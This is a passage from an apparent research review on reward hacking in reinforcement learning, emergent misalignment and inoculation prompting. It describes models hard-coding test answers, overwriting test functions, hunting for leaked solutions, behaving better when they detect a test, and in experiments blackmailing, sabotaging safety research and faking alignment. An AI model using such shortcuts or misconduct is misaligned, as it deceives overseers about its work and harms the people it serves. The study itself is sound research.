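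The model trained on 808,000 of the about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it can't have memorized the results. Training moved a procedure into the weights, but not a search, because long multiplication has no alternative paths to explore. The model also still writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the lowest, and each digit gives it another pass through its layers.

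A given network can absorb only so much. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the working, although it kept over 70% accuracy at four times the speed when it skipped part. On GSM8K, Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 68% with written reasoning, 51% after the reasoning was gradually removed, and 38% when trained on answers only. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion weights, scored 74%, 31% and 28%, so it lost almost all the benefit of the reasoning when the text was removed.

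### Training on the paths of a search

Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting*, used a task that does require search. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and most attempts lead nowhere. The researchers collected search trees, cut them into separate paths from start to finish, and trained a 7-billion-weight model on them with the loss

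J = −(1 − α) log π(y⁺|x) − α log(1 − π(y⁻|x)).

Here y⁺ is a path that worked, y⁻ is one that failed, and α is small. The second term makes failed paths less likely, and it acts mostly on those that currently have high probability under the model. A failed path with probability 0.5 gets about 100 times the weight of one with probability 0.01.

Before training, the model solved 6.2% of problems in a single attempt and 25% with a tree search. Training on its own correct solutions raised the single-attempt figure to 32.5%. Training on paths found by classic search algorithms, which don't use the model, raised it to 56.1%, with 1/180 of the tree search's computing time. Including the failed paths added only 1 to 3 points on average.

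Despite these gains, ordinary fine-tuning quickly made tree search with the model less effective. Much smaller weight updates largely prevented this, but no single model did well both with and without search, so Ni and colleagues trained separate versions. A plausible reason is that tree search needs varied suggestions for the next step and sound judgments of unfinished work, and training on completed paths, unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, does not directly teach either.

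### Learning to write a search

In one experiment, training moved the ability to build a search into the weights, while the search itself still ran outside them. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of choosing items for the highest total value when some items require others, some exclude others, and a pair can be worth far more or less than the two items separately. The researchers used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that solve such problems, rewarding programs that obeyed the constraints and found valuable selections.

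After training, 99.8% of the model's valid results came from programs that used simulated annealing. This method changes a selection at random and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that lowers the value by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T gradually falls, so it can escape a poor solution early and accepts fewer worsening changes later. The untrained model often started writing such a program but got the acceptance rule wrong.

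On average, the trained model's programs came within 5.0% of the best value that any tested method found. The best of 64 programs from the untrained model, given the same prompt, fell short of that value by 28.7%. Running all 64 also took 91 times as much computing time as running one program from the trained model, not counting the time to write them. Programs taken from three training runs, one from each, had an average gap of 4.3% when reused unchanged on 1,000 new problems. The comparable instinct in an organism would be an inborn method of exploring, which the organism would still have to carry out.

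The result is also evidence about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. Massoudi and colleagues searched through 191,699 different programs from the untrained model and found no reusable one that came close, so training probably did more than make an already common solution more frequent. The reward helped considerably, though, by giving partial credit for a program's structure and penalizing simple sorting rules, which the untrained model tended to use.

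### What makes searching costly

The second phase of the Baldwin effect depends on learning being costly. A training loop has no such pressure unless its designers supply one.

Direct imitation in effect creates pressure to move the search into the weights. Ruoss and colleagues' network had to predict each move's value immediately, and Deng and colleagues' model had to answer without writing out its intermediate steps. Neither training target left room for a written search, so each network could improve only by doing more computation inside its layers.

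A reward for correct answers instead favors searching in writing. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers immediately and 90% of the time after writing 5,000 tokens. It earns more reward on average with the text, so training favors writing it. This advantage may be permanent, because every token gives the model another pass through its layers, and a hard enough problem needs more steps than one pass can perform. RLVR reinforces everything in a successful answer, including the written search, so searching in writing becomes a habit, as it did in R1-Zero.

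GRPO puts little pressure on a model to drop the text, even once the model no longer needs it, because it rewards short and long answers equally when all the answers in a group are correct. Similarly, the last unfixed genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation survived because removing them hardly improved fitness.

A length penalty changes this. If an answer of L tokens earns

r = 1(correct) − λL,

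then in the example above, writing pays only while 5,000λ is less than 0.2. In a group where every answer is correct, however, even a tiny penalty has a large effect. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so eight short answers and eight long ones get advantages of +1 and −1 however small λ is. The pressure to shorten is therefore strong on problems that the model already solves reliably. On problems where some answers are wrong, a small penalty matters much less than correctness.

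A model may keep taking extra time even when each step is penalized. The Sokoban network loses 0.1 reward per move, yet it sometimes walks in circles before touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) argue that it does this to gain time to plan. Its plan was worse at the start of these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and then improved faster than usual. When the researchers gave the network six idle steps before it started, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

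Finishing a level earns 10 points and six wasted moves lose 0.6, so wasting them raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about 6 percentage points. The researchers also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the networks stood still more and walked in circles less, but the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

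## Shortcuts found while training on code

Software tests are a convenient verifier because a computer can use them to score thousands of attempts that no person has read. Each test runs the model's program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. But tests cover only some inputs, and the program often runs on the same machine as the tests, so a model can pass without solving the task. It can store the expected answers in its program, replace the tests with weaker ones, or look for a copy of the solution elsewhere on the machine. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

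In one example from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a training problem asked for a function that takes the height and width of a grid and counts the ways to color it under certain rules. The model's program returned 3 for a 1×1 grid, 6 for a 1×2 grid, 580,986 for a 5×5 grid and 0 for every other size.

If a program passes the tests without solving the problem, a search-then-distill loop reinforces it just as it would a real solution. Training also reinforces lucky guesses in mathematics, but a lucky guess rarely helps with the next question. A trick for passing the tests may work on every problem with the same kind of tests, so the model can learn to use it routinely.

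### How the solution and the shortcut compete

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model solves a certain problem with probability 0.02 and passes by a shortcut with probability 0.001. Both earn a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0. In a softmax policy, each outcome i has an adjustable score θ_i, and its probability is

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j).

The plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes each score in proportion to

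p_i (r_i − J),

where r_i is the outcome's reward and J is the average reward, here 0.021. The solution's score gets a push of 0.02 × 0.979 = 0.0196 and the shortcut's gets 0.00098. The solution is 20 times as likely, so its score grows 20 times as fast, and its lead widens with every step. If training follows these averages exactly until 90% of attempts pass, the solution makes up 89.8% of attempts and the shortcut only 0.2%.

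If the model can't solve the problem at all, only attempts that use the shortcut succeed. The shortcut's probability grows slowly at first, because only one attempt in a thousand uses it. But no other solution competes with it, so its probability eventually approaches 1.

The first calculation is too favorable to the solution because it considers only one problem. Suppose each training step covers 100 such problems, each needing its own solution, and one shortcut works on all of them. The shortcut's score then gets 0.00098 from each problem, or 0.098 in total, which is five times what any single solution gets. With 20 problems, the two would be equal. Assuming that each problem needs a separate solution makes this an extreme case, since practice on one problem usually helps a model solve others.

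The calculation also assumes that the model can choose to succeed. In practice, it can only attempt a real solution, which may fail, whereas replacing the tests works almost every time. Suppose nearly all attempts are genuine and 35% of them succeed, so the average reward is about 0.35. A shortcut then earns about 0.65 more than the average genuine attempt. If 90% of genuine attempts succeed, the shortcut's advantage falls to about 0.1. GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero, exaggerates the difference because it gives a success more weight the rarer successes are in its group.

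So reward hacking should appear sooner, and in more training runs, when the problems are too hard for the model. It should take longer to appear when the shortcut is hard to find.

### Tests of the prediction during training

For *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. The model could also pass by writing its own version of run_tests(), the function that checks its work. No prompt or earlier fine-tuning pointed it toward this loophole.

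Easier training problems reduced hacking, as the prediction suggests, both with and without a monitor that checked for hacks during training. Hacking rose sharply even though the model was solving about 35% of problems on average. At that rate, a genuine attempt that compiles earns about 1.55 points on average, while a successful shortcut earns 3.5.

Deng and colleagues studied the same loophole on a larger scale, along with a second one in which the prompt shows example tests and the model can store their answers. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. For each run, they noted the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

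A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. This makes sense if the shortcut's progress depends on how often the model finds real solutions as well as how often it finds the shortcut.

Sampling more answers per problem helps a loop find rare solutions, but it also helps it find rare faults in the verifier, so the onset could come sooner. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the shortcut, a group of 16 answers contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, generating more variants under a faulty evaluation also led the population to the wrong behavior sooner.

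Runs that moved from easy problems to hard ones also reached onset earlier than runs with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order concentrates the hard problems at the end, where real solutions are too rare to compete much with the shortcut. On that account, easy problems help while they are mixed in with hard ones, which could explain why Wong and colleagues found less hacking when training included easier problems. But practice on easy problems doesn't necessarily prepare a model well enough to solve the hard ones without the shortcut.

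To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of three outcomes for each problem: correct, hack and other. In simplified form, it updates these probabilities S after each step by

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) · S_t + β(B_t),

where B_t stands for the answers sampled in that step. The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem. The term β adds changes that don't depend on that tendency, including effects of what training reinforced on other problems. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted the median onset for new training setups of the larger one with a typical error of 11.3%. This accuracy doesn't prove that real training works the same way. It does suggest that the spread of hacking from problem to problem is regular enough to forecast.

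In the runs with visible example tests, programs that passed the examples using a wrong method were fairly common. Programs that stored the expected answers, like the grid-coloring one, were much rarer at first but came to dominate. This is likely because storing the answers works wherever the prompt shows them, while a wrong method for one problem is useless on the next.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings. Accuracy without hacking, measured before the onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. But the loophole remained, and the delay mainly gave engineers more time to stop the run.

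The same competition appears in training on more specialized code. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A 7-billion-weight model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. The paper argues that when a model can't write a correct kernel, hacked ones are probably the only ones to earn a reward, and GRPO's scaling then reinforces them disproportionately. The team switched to a 32-billion-weight model, whose greater ability reduced the pressure to hack, but it still found shortcuts. On tasks that called for combining several operations, it combined the easy ones and left the computationally demanding ones untouched. The team then changed the verifier to give zero reward to any answer that used the reference library's functions.

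*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead varied how hard the shortcut was to find. It trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with hints that revealed the answer either directly or through one, two or three steps of inference. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. The more steps the hint required, the longer the model took to exploit it, but it eventually exploited every version of the hint and earned close to the maximum reward.

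### Shortcuts in finished models

Task difficulty also affects how often models exploit shortcuts after training. Each task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has a standard and a hard version, which share the same interface and available exploits and differ only in the amount of genuine work required. Successful genuine solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit in the standard version, but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of hard tasks, respectively. Models that hacked more in the standard version showed larger increases.

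*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty, and a model could cheat by reading a hidden solution or exploiting a bug. For most of the five models, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played only ten games at each level of each puzzle, so individual cheating rates are imprecise.

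These results don't test the theory directly, since nothing reinforces a shortcut while a finished model is in use, but they are consistent with it. If shortcuts receive their largest advantage in groups where genuine attempts fail, a model could learn to try them when it is stuck. Alternatively, it could work out a shortcut afresh each time, using general problem-solving skill.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Models that had learned to hack in a small programming testbed also hacked on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and on harder LeetCode problems, but every model hacked less often on LeetCode. The paper attributes this to hacks also being harder to carry out successfully on hard problems. Greater difficulty favors shortcuts only if it hinders the real solution more than the shortcut, as it does by design in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

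In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models programming problems they had not seen before, in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some inspected the database where Git, the version-control system, stores old files, and some searched the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The models did this most often on the hardest problems.

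This comes close to a removal test for reward hacking, since the models kept looking for the shortcut after it stopped working. Gui argues that they learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. Their continued searching fits that account, but the experiment did not train the models, and searching a project's history is also a normal part of fixing software. A firmer test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with leaks and one without, and compare how often each looks for leaked answers when there are none.

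Hacking rates now differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI safety firm Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The test covers more than cheating on code. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

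A low rate of shortcuts may partly reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which the author calls very tentative, on how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut on one task with an obvious temptation. It did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

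Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the whole benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in the scoring system of a separate programming task. Training can evidently make good behavior depend on cues in the prompt, so testing a model without such a cue is as important as testing it without the loophole.

### How far learned hacking spreads

A model that overwrites run_tests() may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned to look for whatever determines its score, or to pursue reward in general. All three earn the same reward during training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known example from a simple video game. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned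 to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether mild forms of hacking lead to worse ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery. In a small share of cases, models that had gone through the whole series rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which the training had not taught them to do. The researchers had built the steps leading to this behavior, and Anthropic described the study as a controlled investigation of how it can develop in principle.

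MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used more realistic tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about certain hacks, either through specially written documents or in the prompt. They chose real coding environments from Anthropic's own model training where those hacks worked, and the model learned to use the hacks when trained on them with reinforcement learning.

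Around the same time, the model began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and faked good behavior. As a coding agent, it tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call such broad misbehavior after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

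Because the researchers told the model about the hacks, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them on its own. Wong and colleagues object that this kind of preparation may affect how well the results carry over to other settings. It could also affect the spread itself, if the documents or prompts taught the model to associate hacking with other bad behavior. Wong's and Deng's experiments show that a small model can discover a loophole without such preparation. But the hacking that Deng and colleagues measured was confined to programming problems, so their runs don't show whether hacks a model finds on its own spread as widely.

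Deng and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, as evidence that hacking in training may lead to harmful actions in later use. The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues mention unchecked reward hacking as one suggested explanation, but that doesn't show that any particular part of the model's training caused the break-in.

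### When good behavior spreads

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined the same question for training that is meant to improve behavior. Their main test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then compared several sets of additional training examples:

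| Additional training | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI does not take the bait | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

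In the second row, the model imitates correct actions in situations very much like the test. This is the most direct form of distillation, and it achieved little. Training on the same actions worked far better when the answers also explained why they were right. The advice examples, in which the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, matched the best result with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million.

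Training on situations like the test also lowered a model's misconduct rate without improving its results on separate behavior audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The experimental versions of Sonnet 4 provide better evidence because they started from the same model. The version trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior.

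Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But that later training rewarded the model for avoiding harm, so it did not test whether the improvement would last in coding environments where hacking earns reward.

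Current alignment training leaves gaps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. However, fixes for known faults can generalize widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Existing benchmarks already measured these faults well, so the agents could try many methods and keep those that scored highest, but developers cannot select methods this way for a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

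Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from a given set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different statements of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. This may help explain why rewarding models for passing tests can teach one a narrow trick and lead another to wider misconduct, though Li and colleagues studied alignment training, not reward hacking.

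The two studies' results are not comparable enough to conclude that bad behavior spreads more easily than good. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the effects of rewarding thousands of actions, whereas most of Kutasov and colleagues' comparisons used written examples, and the two groups used different tests. Within Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the effect ranged from almost none on a closely matching test to large on a distant one. They neither claim nor believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it. For that, they write, developers also need to make sure that the rewards agree with the principles they are trying to teach.

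## Behavior drawn out by one prompt and trained for another

A training loop usually reinforces an answer under the same prompt that produced it, but engineers can also collect answers under prompt A and train the model to give them under prompt B. STaR showed the model the correct choice, collected its reasoning, and removed the correct choice from the prompt before training. If A asks for a behavior and B doesn't, the model learns to behave that way without being asked. If B also asks for it, the request already accounts for much of the behavior, so less of the behavior may carry over to ordinary prompts.

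### One set of hacks, three training prompts

Suppose a coding model stores the expected test answers in its program with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + cx)),

where x is 1 if the prompt tells the model to pass the tests by any means, and 0 otherwise. The number b is the model's general tendency to hack, and c is its response to the instruction. With b = −3 and c = 4, the model hacks 4.7% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 73% of the time with the instruction.

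An engineer collects hacked programs written under the instruction and trains the model on them. Each training step raises b in proportion to 1 − P. If the training prompt includes the instruction, the step also raises c by the same amount. The engineer stops training when the model hacks 90% of the time under the training prompt.

| Training prompt | Hacks under that prompt before training | Hacks under an ordinary prompt after training |
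|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.7% | 90% |
| Unrelated instruction, such as to use lowercase letters | 4.7% | 40% |
| Instruction to pass by any means | 73% | 8% |

With the ordinary prompt, b has to rise from −3 to 2.2 by itself. With the instruction, the sum b + c only has to rise from 1 to 2.2, and c accounts for half of the increase. The unrelated instruction also accounts for half, but it starts with no effect on hacking, so the sum has to rise much further. These figures are only an illustration, and there is no reason to expect real networks to divide the change so evenly.

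### Moving a prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a certain prompt as it would with it. The model first answers with the prompt, then learns to give similar answers without it. Askell and colleagues used the method in 2021 in their work on general-purpose assistants, and Snell, Klein and Zhong studied it further in 2022. Researchers now also use it to give models a form of memory, by training a small set of added weights on each new context.

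Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested whether a model could absorb a rule this way. The model had to judge whether groups of three whole numbers fit a hidden rule, one of 24 possibilities. It first judged a set of new cases with the rule in its prompt. Saka then trained it to give the same judgments without the rule. The scores below are the chance that the model ranks a case that fits the rule above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

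| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule in the prompt, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Rule in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| No rule in the prompt, after distillation | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The rule had become almost completely ingrained, according to the removal test. Training the model on the sentence that stated the rule did not ingrain it. After that training, the model could recite the sentence perfectly but scored 0.50 on new cases.

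The model also has to keep following other prompts. In the runs above, its score at applying a different rule given in the prompt fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. In another run, Saka quadrupled the learning rate and used correct labels instead of the model's own judgments. The model learned the trained rule almost perfectly, but its score at following a different one fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

Distillation from a prompt also gains nothing if the prompt doesn't help. On a legal task, Qwen3-8B answered 69% of questions correctly without examples and 66.5% with examples in its prompt. After training on its own labels, it scored 65.5%.

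### Clean answers that still taught hacking

Context distillation can also transfer a tendency that engineers have tried to filter out. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under a system prompt that encouraged hacking. Some of the tests were wrong, and a program counted as a hack if it treated one of those tests as a special case. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept the ones that did not hack, and filtered those again. They also checked many of the remaining solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed.

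Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner then trained the model on the final 146 examples without the encouraging prompt. The training data contained only honest solutions, yet they found that the model hacked more afterwards, even on problems from the same distribution as the training set.

The reasoning before the answers probably explains this. In half of the examples, the reasoning included a mention of a test case. In 32%, the model wrote that it intended to pass the tests, and in 20%, it wrote that one of the tests was wrong. The filter checked only the final programs, but the model was trained to imitate the reasoning too. STaR also checked only the answers, so it kept some flawed arguments.

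Turner takes the result as evidence that training reinforces the thinking that led to an answer as well as the answer. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that a training step makes the text more likely in whatever way is easiest for the network, which may not be through the computation that first produced it. Another reader proposed training on the programs alone. If the increase in hacking then disappeared, that would suggest the reasoning caused it.

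Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. This works mainly between models that share the same starting weights, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. But in every model, training without the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training on the same kind of data with the prompt left in. So subliminal learning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, and the change of prompt itself matters.

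The post also reports that the filtered data produced nearly as much hacking as normal training on only hacks. This comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the normal training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, and explicitly requesting a behavior during training can limit how far it spreads.

### Asking for the behavior during training

*Inoculation prompting* uses that limit on purpose. Engineers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and remove it before people use the model. Two groups developed the idea independently in 2025 and settled on the same name.

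Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to grade-school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training on them, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even in reply to unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt. Without that line at test time, the model almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with a line about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

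They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. They tested it on datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. On all three, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehavior. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general and not the specific task.

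In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method more directly on hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test, then counted how many of the model's new programs also passed two hidden tests. Although every training solution was a hack, with two of the four inoculation prompts the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. They suggest that the model still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked examples.

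The method also worked to varying degrees on three other problems: falsely associating mentions of ambiance with high scores in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and replying rudely in online debates.

### Why a request limits what the model learns

The worked example implies that requests which bring out the behavior more strongly before training will inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four settings. Unrelated instructions generally did much worse than relevant ones, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

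Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a model new associations. They trained it to write in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. In this second round of training, "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

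The Qwen-2-7B result fits the worked example less well. None of the inoculation prompts made the model hack before training, yet they worked far better than unrelated instructions. The model had not learned to follow instructions before this training but may have learned to during it, after which the request could begin to account for the hacks.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both groups fine-tuned models on fixed examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead used inoculation in reinforcement learning. Their models became broadly misaligned after learning to hack Anthropic's coding environments, and Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%.

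*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning. The prompts describe particular hacks, such as making a program exit before the tests can fail. One is an instruction to hack whenever possible, to help developers find weaknesses in their environments. The paper also tested whether fine-tuning on specially written documents could similarly protect a model from emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

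In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so asking for hacks can also make it produce more of them. With the figures from the worked example, a batch of 1,000 answers would contain about 730 hacks with the instruction and 47 without it. Riché and colleagues list this shift toward unwanted strategies among the method's known drawbacks.

Azarbal and colleagues addressed it in 2025 with *recontextualization*, which uses different prompts for writing the answers and for training on them. In the version that Wichers and colleagues describe, the model writes its answers under the ordinary prompt and is then trained on the successful ones under a prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues report that this can reduce exploitation of badly specified rewards. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had used the same term for the perfect-labels experiment, where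 the prompt changed in the opposite direction and hacking increased.

### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted behavior, tied to a trigger. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for harmful behavior outside the range of normal prompts. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to Waddington's flies, which came to show a defect without the heat that first produced it.

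Prompts other than the original inoculation prompt can also trigger the behavior. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models inoculated while learning to write insecure code still showed broad misalignment when given a short system prompt about code security. That prompt had not appeared in training and did not ask for misconduct. Riché and colleagues found that prompts could bring out the behavior if they contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary prompts would miss these triggers.

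Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of them, Qwen 2.5, hacked more when told to and complied more often with other harmful requests.

The method can be very sensitive to small changes in wording. In the mathematics experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Preliminary results also suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Developers also have to know which behavior to ask for, so the method does little against faults nobody has anticipated.

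Inoculation also fails when the model can't or won't do what the prompt asks. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. The model could not use the cipher at the start, so asking for it had no effect, and inoculation did not stop the model from learning it. In another test, a model refused to write hate speech even when the training prompt told it to, then learned the hate speech from the training data.

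As an alternative, Riché and colleagues replace the request with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train this adapter on unrelated data to produce the unwanted behavior. They then attach it and keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the main task, and discard it afterward. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behavior, training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it. This method worked on both the cipher and the hate speech.

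Across nine tests in five model families, the basic version suppressed unwanted behavior strongly and left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. But it also suppressed more of the behavior the researchers wanted to keep. Two variants kept more of that behavior but left more triggers. The averages are too uncertain to say how much better the adapters are overall.

### When a network stops using its prompt

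In inoculation, engineers choose whether the training prompt accounts for a behavior. Ku and colleagues trained a network that could use either its prompt or its weights, and they varied how reliable the prompt was and how stable the right answer remained during training.

In the handwritten-character task, the label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ. After every training step, each character's true label stayed the same with probability γ and otherwise switched. Ku and colleagues measured stability as α = 2γ − 1, which is 0 if the labels are random at each step and 1 if they never change.

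In the other task, the model saw ten points on a wave y = A sin(x + φ) and predicted another point. The researchers made the prompt less reliable by adding noise to the ten points, and the environment less stable by making the height A and the shift φ change faster.

Using prompts that contradicted the current training environment, they calculated

S = E_w / (E_p + E_w).

E_p is the model's error against the answer in the prompt, and E_w is its error against the answer it should have stored. A score near 1 means the model followed the prompt, and a score near 0 means it relied on its weights.

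On both tasks, models relied more on their weights as the environment became more stable. When the environment changed quickly and the prompt was reliable, the models followed the prompt. With characters, when stability was below 0.95, the outcome depended mainly on how reliable the prompt was.

A rough calculation suggests why. Each training step queried 128 of the 1,623 characters, so a given character came up about once every 13 steps. With α = 0.95, even a perfectly stored label would be right only about 76% of the time when the character next appeared.

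The models learned the easier strategy first. A transformer can easily copy a label from the prompt but is slow to memorize 1,623 labels. For waves, learning one typical curve is easier than working out a new curve from ten points. When Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing easier, the models first relied on their weights and later switched to the prompt.

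The models that kept copying from always-correct prompts, even though the labels never changed, differ from what theory predicts for organisms. Organisms in such a stable environment should lose their flexibility, because maintaining it lowers their fitness. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may have almost no downside for a transformer, or that the alternative is too hard to learn.

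The loss function supports this explanation. If the prompt is right 95% of the time, a model that only copies from it has an average loss of at least 0.20, which storing the labels can reduce to zero. If the prompt is always right, copying alone can bring the loss to zero, so storing the labels can't reduce it further. Inoculation relies on much the same effect.

### Leaving lessons in the prompt

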